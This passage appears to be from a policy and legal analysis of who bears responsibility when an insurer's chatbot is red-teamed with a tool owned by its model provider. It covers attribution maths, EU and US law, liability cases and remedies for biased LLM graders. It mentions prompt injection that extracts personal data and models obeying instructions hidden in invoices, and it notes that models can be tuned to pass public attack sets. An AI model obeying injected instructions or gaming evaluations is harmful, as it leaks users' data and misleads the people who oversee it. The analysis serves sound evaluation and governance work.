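The most detailed chart is CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group, and its reviewers included staff from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. It describes a familiar quarrel after an attacker uses prompt injection to get personal data out of a chatbot: the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company points to its customer, and the application's developers cite the model's limitations. CoSAI's remedy is to divide the accountability in advance:

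- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform answers for isolating customers from one another, which limits the damage.
- The application's developer answers for guardrails, input checks and access to data.
- The organisation that deploys the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and responding to incidents.

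The insurer developed its own assistant, so it would have the duties of both developer and deployer.

CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but its chart doesn't always identify one. The chart makes the model provider accountable for "content filtering" and the application developer accountable for "application safety systems", and the insurer's filter could be either. On a hosted platform, the chart assigns the system prompt to the customer, the instructions for using tools to the agent platform, and the built-in safety instructions to the model provider, while retrieved documents are "shared". The model receives text from all these sources together, so there may be no single party accountable for a conflict between two instructions.

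The framework is also narrower than its title suggests, because CoSAI works on security and excludes safety, hallucinations and harmful content. It would therefore cover a stolen claim file but probably not an invented promise of a payout. CoSAI leaves liability and penalties to laws and contracts.

All these companies leave at least some testing of the finished application to the customer, who may get the testing tool from the company that supplied the model. In its example list of minimum evidence, CoSAI asks platforms for a SOC 2 report, which an outside auditor writes. It asks model providers for red-team results but doesn't specify that an outsider must produce them.

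### Two true reports on the same repairs

Suppose somebody improves both the insurer's prompt and the model, and runs the same attacks on every combination of old and new:

| | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 12% fail | 7% fail |
| Improved prompt | 6% fail | 4% fail |

OpenAI could report that a better prompt cut the failure rate from 12 to 6 per cent, and that an improved model then cut it to 4. The insurer could report that the improved model cut the rate from 12 to 7 per cent, and that the better prompt then cut it to 4. All of these numbers would be correct, but OpenAI's readers would conclude that the prompt caused three-quarters of the failures that the repairs removed, while the insurer's readers would attribute most of them to the model.

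The reports differ because some failures occur only when both faults are present. In 200 attacks, the original assistant fails 24 times and the fully repaired one fails 8 times. If neither repair causes new failures, only the better prompt removes 6 of the 16 failures that disappear, only the better model removes 4, and either repair removes the other 6. Those last 6 count toward whichever repair is made first.

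A standard solution is the Shapley value, which averages each component's contribution over every possible order. *AgentSHAP* (2025) uses the same rule to measure how much each tool contributes to an AI agent's answer. With two repairs there are only two orders:

| Order | Credit to the prompt | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt first | 6 points | 2 points |
| Model first | 3 points | 5 points |
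| Average | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |

The average divides the 6 shared failures equally between the two faults, which seems fair if nothing else distinguishes them. But it doesn't show who should have acted. For example, rewriting a prompt might take an afternoon while retraining a model might take months, or OpenAI might have known about the weakness for a year without telling its customers.

The split also depends on what counts as a repair to the prompt. If the model tends to obey instructions hidden in invoices, the insurer can add a line telling it to ignore them. The resulting drop in failures is attributed to the prompt in the calculation, although the insurer has only worked around a weakness in the model. The statement "prompt changes resolved half of the failures" would be true, but many readers would take it to mean that the prompt had caused those failures.

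A provider can shift even more blame by never testing a change to the model. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) shows the same problem in simulated payment systems, where software agents lost money either through their own decisions or because messages between the systems arrived late or not at all. One method of assigning blame could test changes only to the agent's actions. It blamed the agent in all 365 cases where lost or delayed messages had caused the loss. These losses totaled about $114,000. Correcting the actions it named recovered none of that money, while repairing the messages that had caused the losses recovered all of it.

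Sharma notes that the method was bound to fail this way because it could not identify a message as the cause. The dollar figures come from a simulation whose agents followed fixed rules, so they don't show how large the error would be in a real company. But the same logic applies to a testing service that varies only the customer's prompt, permissions and filters. It would find only faults the customer can fix, even if nobody had designed it to protect the model's maker.

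### What access a fair comparison needs

To measure all four failure rates, a tester needs both prompts and both models, and must keep everything else the same, including the documents, tools, filter settings, attacks and grader. The insurer can supply most of this but usually not the improved model, because it can't edit a model hosted by OpenAI or a partner. OpenAI may not fix the weakness until its next release, if at all.

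The insurer can switch to a different model, which Promptfoo makes easy. Comparing the two models is a good way to decide whether to switch, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much one flaw in the old model mattered, because the new model will differ in many other ways and the insurer may have tuned its prompt to the old one. With an open model, the insurer could do the retraining itself if it had the expertise, and would then be partly responsible for the model too.

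Even with full access, the comparison takes a lot of testing. The averages of 4.5 and 3.5 per cent differ by one percentage point, as do the failure rates of 6 and 7 per cent after a single repair. By the approximation used earlier for false-pass rates, a tester would need about 9,500 attacks on each version to reliably distinguish a 6 per cent failure rate from 7 per cent. Running the same attacks on both versions might reduce the number somewhat, but 200 would be far too few.

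More components also mean more combinations to test. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes a benchmark that swaps the parts of an AI agent in every possible combination. If each of the claims assistant's seven components had an old and a new version, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Running only 200 attacks on each would produce 25,600 answers to grade.

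A model can respond differently to the same input, which complicates the comparison further. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) warns that rerunning an agent from an early step also reruns every later step. An early step that had nothing to do with the failure can therefore seem to matter because a later step happened to go better in the rerun. Testers need to repeat each run many times and can't rely on the size of one step's effect to find the cause.

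OpenAI is better placed than the insurer to run the comparison because it could test all four combinations in Presence, but it has a stake in how blame is assigned. If it published all four rates, readers could calculate the credit in either order themselves.

The insurer can get part of the answer alone by copying Nushi and colleagues, who didn't need to rebuild any component. Their most expensive test, which corrected all three components for 1,000 photographs, cost $1,850. Whenever the assistant requested the wrong claim file, an employee could correct the request and let the other components continue. The insurer could then count how many failures would be prevented if the model always requested the right file, which is probably more than any real upgrade would prevent. The insurer would need to see and edit what passes between the model and its tools. It can do that in software it built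 itself, but another company's platform may not allow it.

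## What the law asks of each party, and who pays for harm

Suppose the claims assistant tells the policyholder with the sagging ceiling that an adjuster will come on Thursday, and the ceiling falls on her while she is still using the kitchen. A regulator might investigate whether anyone broke a duty to test the assistant, and could impose a fine even if the ceiling had held. A court would decide who has to compensate her, which could be a company that had done every test the law requires. Under the main AI laws in the EU and the US, a pass from a model provider's tool doesn't settle either question. It can be evidence, but how much it helps varies from law to law.

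### Whether the claims assistant is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, from providers of AI systems. A company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, even if the system is only for its own use. An insurer that builds its own claims assistant is therefore both the assistant's provider and its deployer.

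Most of the Act's testing duties apply only to high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but doesn't mention claims handling. A home insurer's claims assistant is therefore probably not high-risk, and the Act wouldn't require anyone to red-team it. A health insurer's assistant that recommended premiums would be high-risk.

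In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for listed uses such as insurance pricing to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Private companies' systems that are in service before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the health insurer launched its assistant in November 2027, it could run the assistant for years without meeting the duties. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, but no court has decided that.

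Financial law may require tests where the AI Act doesn't. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, all but the smallest insurers must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers must be independent. They may be the insurer's own staff, but then the insurer must avoid conflicts of interest in designing and running the tests. DORA addresses IT failures and attacks, so it fits a stolen claim file better than a careless promise of a payout. Its independence rule, like the AI Act's rules for notified bodies, covers the testers but not the maker of the grader they use.

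### What OpenAI owes as a model provider

OpenAI's duties under the AI Act don't depend on what the insurer builds. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model provider must document how it trained and tested its model, including evaluation results, and give the documentation to the authorities if they ask. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties.

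The article mentions evaluation results only in the file for the authorities. OpenAI might therefore tell the Commission how often its model obeys instructions hidden in a document, and tell the insurer only that it sometimes does. The insurer could argue that it needs the number to understand the model's limitations. If OpenAI refused, the insurer could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Any company that builds on a model can complain, whether or not its system is high-risk.

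Providers of models that could cause harm on a very large scale have extra duties. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art tools and carry out adversarial testing, also called red teaming, under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The accompanying recital, an explanatory note that helps courts interpret the law, allows "internal or independent external testing". So the Act itself lets OpenAI attack its own model with its own tool and grade the answers with another of its models.

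The Code of Practice, which the Commission endorses as one way to comply, is stricter about this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires qualified independent outsiders to assess a model for systemic risk, and the provider must give them adequate access. That can include access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Outside assessment isn't required if the model is already proven to be comparably safe to another, or if the provider can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

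Following the Code is optional, and a company can show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. An outside evaluator who follows that chapter will look for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The evaluator won't examine the insurer's lookup tool, which has excessive access to claim files, because the tool isn't part of the model.

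Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be about $600 million. That gives OpenAI a good reason to do its own model tests properly, but the rules on model providers set no standard for the testing tools it sells.

### What the builder of a high-risk system has to show

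The health insurer with the pricing assistant will have much heavier duties once they apply. It must test the system before putting it into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Promptfoo's settings make it easy for a team that sees a 6 per cent failure rate to raise the limit from 5 to 7 per cent, but the team would then have trouble claiming it had defined the threshold beforehand. The system must also withstand attempts to manipulate it with hostile inputs, so some form of red teaming is hard to avoid.

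The Act doesn't require an outsider to do the testing. It defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of the system, but neither that definition nor the testing rules specify who must run the test or own the grader.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, builders of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance, without an outside assessor (a "notified body"). The exception is biometric systems such as facial recognition, which need an outside assessment unless the builder has fully applied official standards. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

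Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the three parts of self-assessment. The builder checks its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that the way it designed and monitors the system matches that documentation. The health insurer could lawfully run Promptfoo with an OpenAI grader on an OpenAI-based assistant, put the score in the file and sign a declaration that the system complies.

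The builder assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration. Under the Act, a builder that follows official European standards is presumed to have met the requirements they cover, and certificates from certain cybersecurity schemes have a similar effect. A pass from a commercial testing tool creates no such presumption. If the assistant turned out to be easy to manipulate, a national authority could fine the insurer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, and the insurer couldn't use the pass from OpenAI's tool as a defence.

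A health insurer that bought the assistant from a software firm would usually be only a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* would require it to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the insurer had reason to think the system posed a risk, it would have to stop using the system and inform the builder and the authorities. The article does not require the insurer to red-team the system before launch.

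Insurers that use AI to price life or health cover must also assess how it might affect people's fundamental rights. In similar cases, they may rely on an assessment the system's developer has already done. A supervisor could therefore receive one document from the developer and another from the insurer, both based on a single test the developer ran on its own system.

### How duties move between companies

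A buyer can become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways: putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a health insurer bought a general office assistant and used it to set premiums, the insurer would take on the duty to test and certify it for that use.

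The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. The Digital Omnibus specified that this help means technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The insurer would need roughly the same information and access to compare faults in the model with faults in its own prompt. However, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the new provider would then have to test the system without a right to the access that would make testing easier.

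Under a separate rule, whoever supplies an AI model, tool, service or component that is "used or integrated in" a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that negotiators had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to model providers and make breaches punishable. The final text names AI models, and breaches can lead to the same maximum fine as a failure to comply by the system's provider.

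CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are more complex than the roles in the Act. Presence is an example, since OpenAI and the customer both shape the agent. If the agent were high-risk, its provider would presumably be the company whose name it carried. For an insurance assistant, that would usually be the insurer.

### Whether the supplier rule covers a testing tool

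The supplier rule is the part of the AI Act most likely to give a customer rights against the seller of an evaluation tool, but it isn't clear that the rule applies. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* supports applying it, because it lists "model testing and evaluation" among the purposes for which companies supply tools and services. If the rule applies, the health insurer could require the seller to disclose how often the grader passes unsafe answers.

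The wording also supports the opposite, narrower reading. The recital refers to tools that the provider incorporates into the AI system, and the article to tools used or integrated *in* it. Promptfoo attacks an assistant from outside and doesn't run when a customer uses it. A guardrail that screens every message is clearly part of the system, and an evaluator that keeps scoring conversations after launch, which a platform such as Frontier might offer, may be too. The narrower reading seems more natural for a tool that runs only before launch, but it leaves the recital's mention of testing with little effect. No court appears to have decided the question.

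Even on the wider reading, there is an exception for tools and services that a company makes available to the public under a free and open-source licence. Its effect on Promptfoo differs from part to part:

| What the insurer uses | Does the open-source exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Promptfoo's published code | Yes, because it has the MIT licence |
| Attack generation on Promptfoo's servers | Probably not, because the open licence covers the published code and not the hosted service |
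| An OpenAI model as grader | No, because the exception leaves out general-purpose models |
| Promptfoo's paid version or OpenAI Red Teaming | Probably not, because customers buy them on commercial terms |

But the supplier rule covers the grader only if the grader is "used in" the high-risk system. The model inside the assistant certainly is, so the insurer has a firmer right to information about the model under test than about the grader.

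The Act's penalty may also treat sellers of test software unequally. It applies to "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as system and model providers, deployers, importers and similar companies. A firm that sells only test software may not fit any of these categories, but OpenAI does because it provides models. If courts read the penalty literally, OpenAI could be fined for failing to make an agreement about Promptfoo, while an independent competitor could not be fined for the same failure.

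### American laws that stop at the model developer

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says all three focus on the most severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The laws would apply to OpenAI as a developer, but not to an insurer that builds on its models.

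Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an outside audit. From 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. Developers must also publish a report with each new model that covers how much third-party evaluators took part in assessing it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

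Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements. The framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of that duty in 2028 too. An auditor would check whether OpenAI had followed its plan. OpenAI could pass every year even if Promptfoo's grader missed half of all data leaks in insurance chatbots, because the audit would not test the grader.

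Victims can't use these laws directly to get compensation. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, and that California lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties (though whistleblowers there can sue over retaliation). An injured policyholder would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's law applies to companies that use AI. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced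 by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado dropped its requirements for risk assessment programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Companies must instead make disclosures and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). A pass from a testing tool is therefore less useful in Colorado. Under the old law, an insurer could have offered the result as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, but a good score is no defence to a charge that it failed to notify a customer.

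Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) explains that under the new law, liability depends on the technology's intended use, and contract terms are void if they make one party pay for another's violations. So a developer couldn't use its standard terms to make the insurer pay for the developer's failure to disclose something.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, has the nearest deadline. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

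Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a more basic gap, because it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm could help design a company's controls and later give a favourable opinion on them. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her description of the gap is specific enough to check against the accord's text.

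Like the state laws on frontier models, the accord concerns the developers' own safeguards:

| Law or commitment | Whom it binds | Outside assessor | Must anyone test a customer's application? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | Providers of general-purpose models | Optional in the Act; expected under the Code of Practice, with two exceptions | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Builders and deployers, from December 2027 | Rare outside biometrics and regulated products | Yes, the builder |
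| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | No audit duty | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual audit of large developers from 2028 | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | None | No, it relies on disclosure and records |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Yes, by 31 December 2026 | No |

Only one row requires a test of the kind Promptfoo performs, and the company that must do it may mark its own work.

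### The deployer usually pays first

An injured or misled customer will normally seek compensation from the company they dealt with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger he could apply for a discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Other courts don't have to follow this decision, but an insurer whose assistant wrongly promised a payout would face much the same argument.

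Where liability depends on reasonable care, the insurer could help its defense by showing that it had run 200 attacks and fixed the problems they revealed. If it had relied only on Microsoft's safety evaluations, the policyholder's lawyer could point out that Microsoft advises customers against doing so. The lawyer could also ask why the insurer used a grader supplied by the model's maker when it could have switched graders by changing a few lines in a file. No reported case appears to have been decided on that question yet.

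Under Europe's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the insurer could be liable for its assistant. Passing a safety evaluation would help the insurer only as far as it suggested that the assistant wasn't defective.

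Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, even if the manufacturer didn't have it. If an independent grader would have caught the dangerous answer about the ceiling, the insurer can't defend itself by showing that OpenAI's grader missed it. Some EU countries may limit this defence.

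Test records can even work against the company that made them. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, which could include the transcripts. If the company refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act's testing duties might qualify, which would link the duty to test to liability for harm.

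The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or invasion of privacy. The policyholder under the ceiling might therefore have a claim, but one who relied on a false promise of a payout would have to use contract or consumer law. Someone whose claim file leaked could seek compensation under data protection law from the company that decided how to use the data.

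Even in the ceiling case, it's unclear whether the directive applies, because it treats software as a product but not information, and a chatbot is software that produces information. The insurer could argue that incorrect information, not the software, hurt the policyholder. She could reply that the assistant was designed to recognise emergencies and failed to do so. European courts haven't yet had to decide between these arguments.

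### When the model's maker is liable as a component supplier

Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer if the component made the whole product defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide it between themselves. Here the obvious component is OpenAI's model. OpenAI could defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the insurer's design or in the instructions the insurer gave it. The companies would then have to argue over how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the prompt, and neither can easily make that comparison alone.

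A testing tool fits this rule less well, because it isn't part of the finished assistant and doesn't create the defects it misses. The policyholder could argue that the tool was itself a defective product. The maker of a smoke alarm that fails to sound may be liable to the people in the house, even though the alarm didn't start the fire. But a testing tool warns the developer rather than the person in danger, and the developer might have ignored the warning, so causation would be harder to prove. Promptfoo's open-source licence wouldn't necessarily exempt it from the directive, which excludes free software only when a company supplies it outside commercial activity, because OpenAI sells services around Promptfoo. No court has ruled on these questions.

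The leading American decision on the liability of a model's supplier is an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued Google and the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's founders had developed its underlying model while working at Google, and that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the product liability claims to continue to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The judge also accepted that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer if the mother proved her allegations.

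The court ruled only on whether the claims could proceed. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided what Google had done and no appeal court reviewed the legal reasoning. Under that reasoning, a company that sells a non-defective component usually isn't liable for what a customer builds with it, but it may be if it takes a substantial part in building the component into the product. OpenAI would have a fairly good defence if the insurer had only bought access to a model, but a weaker one in Presence, where its own engineers help to build the agent.

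### Those who vouch for somebody else's product

A testing company might also be liable for what it says about a product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, then slipped on her kitchen floor. She sued Hearst, the magazine's publisher, claiming the shoes were dangerously slippery and Hearst had either not tested them or tested them carelessly. A California appeal court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested examiner with special knowledge, profited from the seal, and encouraged the public to rely on it. But the court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable, as it might have held the manufacturer. It reasoned that Hearst shouldn't be liable for a single bad pair if the general design was good.

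Most of the facts that counted against Hearst are missing when an insurer runs Promptfoo. OpenAI awards no seal, makes no claim to be disinterested and publishes nothing about the insurer's assistant. The policyholder doesn't know the test took place, so she can't have relied on it. *Hanberry* also concerned a physical injury, and courts are generally less willing to compensate third parties for financial losses caused by a careless report. The policyholder would have a stronger claim if the insurer advertised that "OpenAI Red Teaming" had tested its assistant, and OpenAI had agreed to the wording because it helped to sell the service. An insurer that relied on a false statement by OpenAI about the grader's accuracy might have its own claim, subject to their contract.

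Official certifiers have stronger duties, but injured people have found it hard to sue them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a German patient argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected the company's records. The EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or search business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent in a separate case in 2021.

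*Schmitt* was decided under medical device rules that stricter ones have since replaced. The AI Act also creates notified bodies without saying when they must compensate victims, so a similar dispute could arise over a certified AI system. OpenAI has no such official role, and the case for giving Promptfoo a notified body's duties is weak. But the idea that warning signs increase a tester's responsibility could also apply in ordinary negligence. If users had repeatedly reported that the grader missed leaks in Portuguese and OpenAI had done nothing, its legal position would be worse than if nobody had noticed the problem.

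### What the contracts leave to the customer

Contracts put most of the remaining risk on the insurer. Promptfoo's MIT licence provides the software without warranty and excludes the authors' liability for claims and damages. An insurer that used the free version and missed a leak could probably recover nothing under that licence.

OpenAI's 2025 standard business terms make customers responsible for deciding whether the model's output is accurate and suitable for their use, with human review where appropriate. The terms also disclaim most warranties and generally limit OpenAI's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review. Large customers may negotiate better terms, and Presence's terms may well be different.

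Such terms bind the insurer but not the policyholder. Under the Product Liability Directive, companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but the insurer and OpenAI might still be able to limit what they owe each other. Suppose the insurer pays OpenAI €1 million a year and must pay €3 million to people injured by a defect in the model. If the limit holds, the insurer can recover at most €1 million and loses the other €2 million, even though OpenAI supplied both the defective model and the tool that passed it. Whether the limit holds depends on national law, and no court has yet ruled on one in a case like this.

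## Which remedies address which part of the problem

An insurer that can recover little from OpenAI after a failure needs an accurate test before launch. When OpenAI supplies both the model and the testing tool, five problems can arise. OpenAI's commercial motive can affect which attacks and grading rules its staff write. The grader can favour related models, and it can share blind spots with the model or its filter. The test can vary only the parts that the insurer controls, which shifts the blame for failures onto the insurer. The transcripts can reach a company that has its own uses for them. Some remedies need only an extra line in a report, while others would need a new law, but the effort a remedy takes does not reliably predict how many of these problems it reduces.

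### Disclosing the owner and the grader

The mildest remedy is to label each test report with the tool's owner, the grader, the model's supplier and anyone who changed the grading rules after seeing results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds that evaluators should state what they are testing for and in which context. All this takes almost no work, because the grader must already be specified in the software that calls it.

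Disclosure can backfire, though. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers who earned more from high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with about $17 without disclosure, and their errors were larger. Advisers may have felt that the warning freed them to exaggerate, or they may have been offsetting the discount they expected.

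Later experiments suggest that the effects of disclosure depend on how it is made. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found a benefit of disclosure, as advisers who could turn down a conflicting payment did so more often if accepting it meant having to disclose it.

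People are unlikely to feel awkward about ignoring a score on a screen. They seem more likely to feel that pressure in OpenAI Presence, where OpenAI's engineers may be in the room when the insurer's staff discuss the results. The 2014 finding is more encouraging. OpenAI can't stop selling models, but a compulsory label might push it to stop making its own model the default grader.

A bare statement of the conflict also doesn't tell a supervisor how to correct the score, because OpenAI's interests could bias it in either direction. A measured error rate would let the supervisor estimate the correction. For example, if the report showed that the grader had missed 12 of 100 failures labelled by people, and the test found 22 failures, the supervisor could estimate the true number at about 25 (22 / 0.88).

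### Changing the grader and publishing the code

Switching to another company's grader directly addresses self-preference but does less about shared blind spots. The switch takes minutes in Promptfoo and costs whatever the other company charges. It also keeps the graded answers away from OpenAI, though some attacks still need Promptfoo's servers.

The option helps only people who use it. Promptfoo could make every user choose a grader during setup and show a warning when the grader and the tested model come from the same family. The warning would also expose the configuration mistake that lets an assistant grade itself unnoticed. The insurer could stop a team from trying graders until it finds a lenient one by recording its choice of grader, rules and threshold in a dated file before the first run.

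The insurer can detect some failures without a grader model. It can put an invented phrase in each test customer's file, such as a street name that exists nowhere else, and have a short program search the assistant's answers for that phrase. A match proves a leak, whoever owns the tool. The program would miss a leak that the assistant paraphrased, so this check supplements a grader instead of replacing it.

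Open test code makes it harder for a provider to act on a motive to skew its tests, because outsiders can check whether the attacks on OpenAI's models are as hard as those on Claude, which parts of an application the tests never vary, and what data the software sends out. But anyone can also train a model on published attacks, and the model may then pass without being safer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an analysis of companies that rank AI models, gives this as the reason some evaluators keep their questions secret, which prevents outsiders from checking them.

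An assessor can publish the method and most of the attacks while holding back a fresh set. If an assistant resists 98 per cent of the public attacks but only 90 per cent of equally hard hidden ones, somebody has probably tuned it to the public test. The hidden set loses its value once the developer has seen it, so somebody has to keep paying for new attacks.

### Checking the grader against people

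People can find failures a grader missed, including those every available model would miss. They need to read some, but not all, of the answers the grader passed.

Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 attacks and the grader fails 30 answers. Claims staff from outside the product team read those 30 and agree that 25 are unsafe. They also read a random fifth of the 970 passes (194 answers) and find 4 unsafe. That suggests about 20 false passes, so the best estimate of the failure rate is 4.5 per cent instead of the reported 3. With only 4 false passes in the sample, the true figure could be roughly 3 to 7.5 per cent. At five minutes a transcript, the reading would take about 19 hours.

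This corrects one score. Showing that the grader is more lenient with a related model requires hundreds of confirmed unsafe answers from each model, which few insurers will collect. OpenAI, Microsoft and other sellers could run this test once for all their customers and publish their graders' miss rates for each model family, preferably on answers that an outsider chose and labelled.

Human reviewers address both self-preference and shared blind spots, as long as they can recognise the failure. They may miss faulty code or a subtle medical error. They also can't judge attacks that the test leaves out, so a provider with a motive to omit the hardest ones could still get a flattering score.

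### Panels of graders from different makers

The insurer could have three graders from three companies mark every answer. How much this helps depends on the voting rule and on how many mistakes the graders share. In the table below, each grader alone misses 20 per cent of unsafe answers.

| Rule for failing an answer | Missed if errors are unrelated | Missed if one unsafe answer in ten fools all three |
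|---|---|---|
| At least two graders fail it | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Any one grader fails it | 0.8% | 10.1% |

No voting rule can get below 10 per cent in the last column, because all three graders pass those answers. The stricter rule also produces more false alarms. If each grader wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe answers, independently of the others, the panel wrongly fails about 14 per cent, so somebody has to read about 128 of every 900 safe answers.

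A panel of three graders reduces the effect of self-preference, since the related grader can't decide a majority vote alone. But it costs three times as much as one grader and worsens the data access problem, because three companies receive the transcripts unless some of the graders run on the insurer's own machines. For many insurers, one unrelated grader and a day or two of human reading would probably be better value.

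### Separate staff and pay inside the provider

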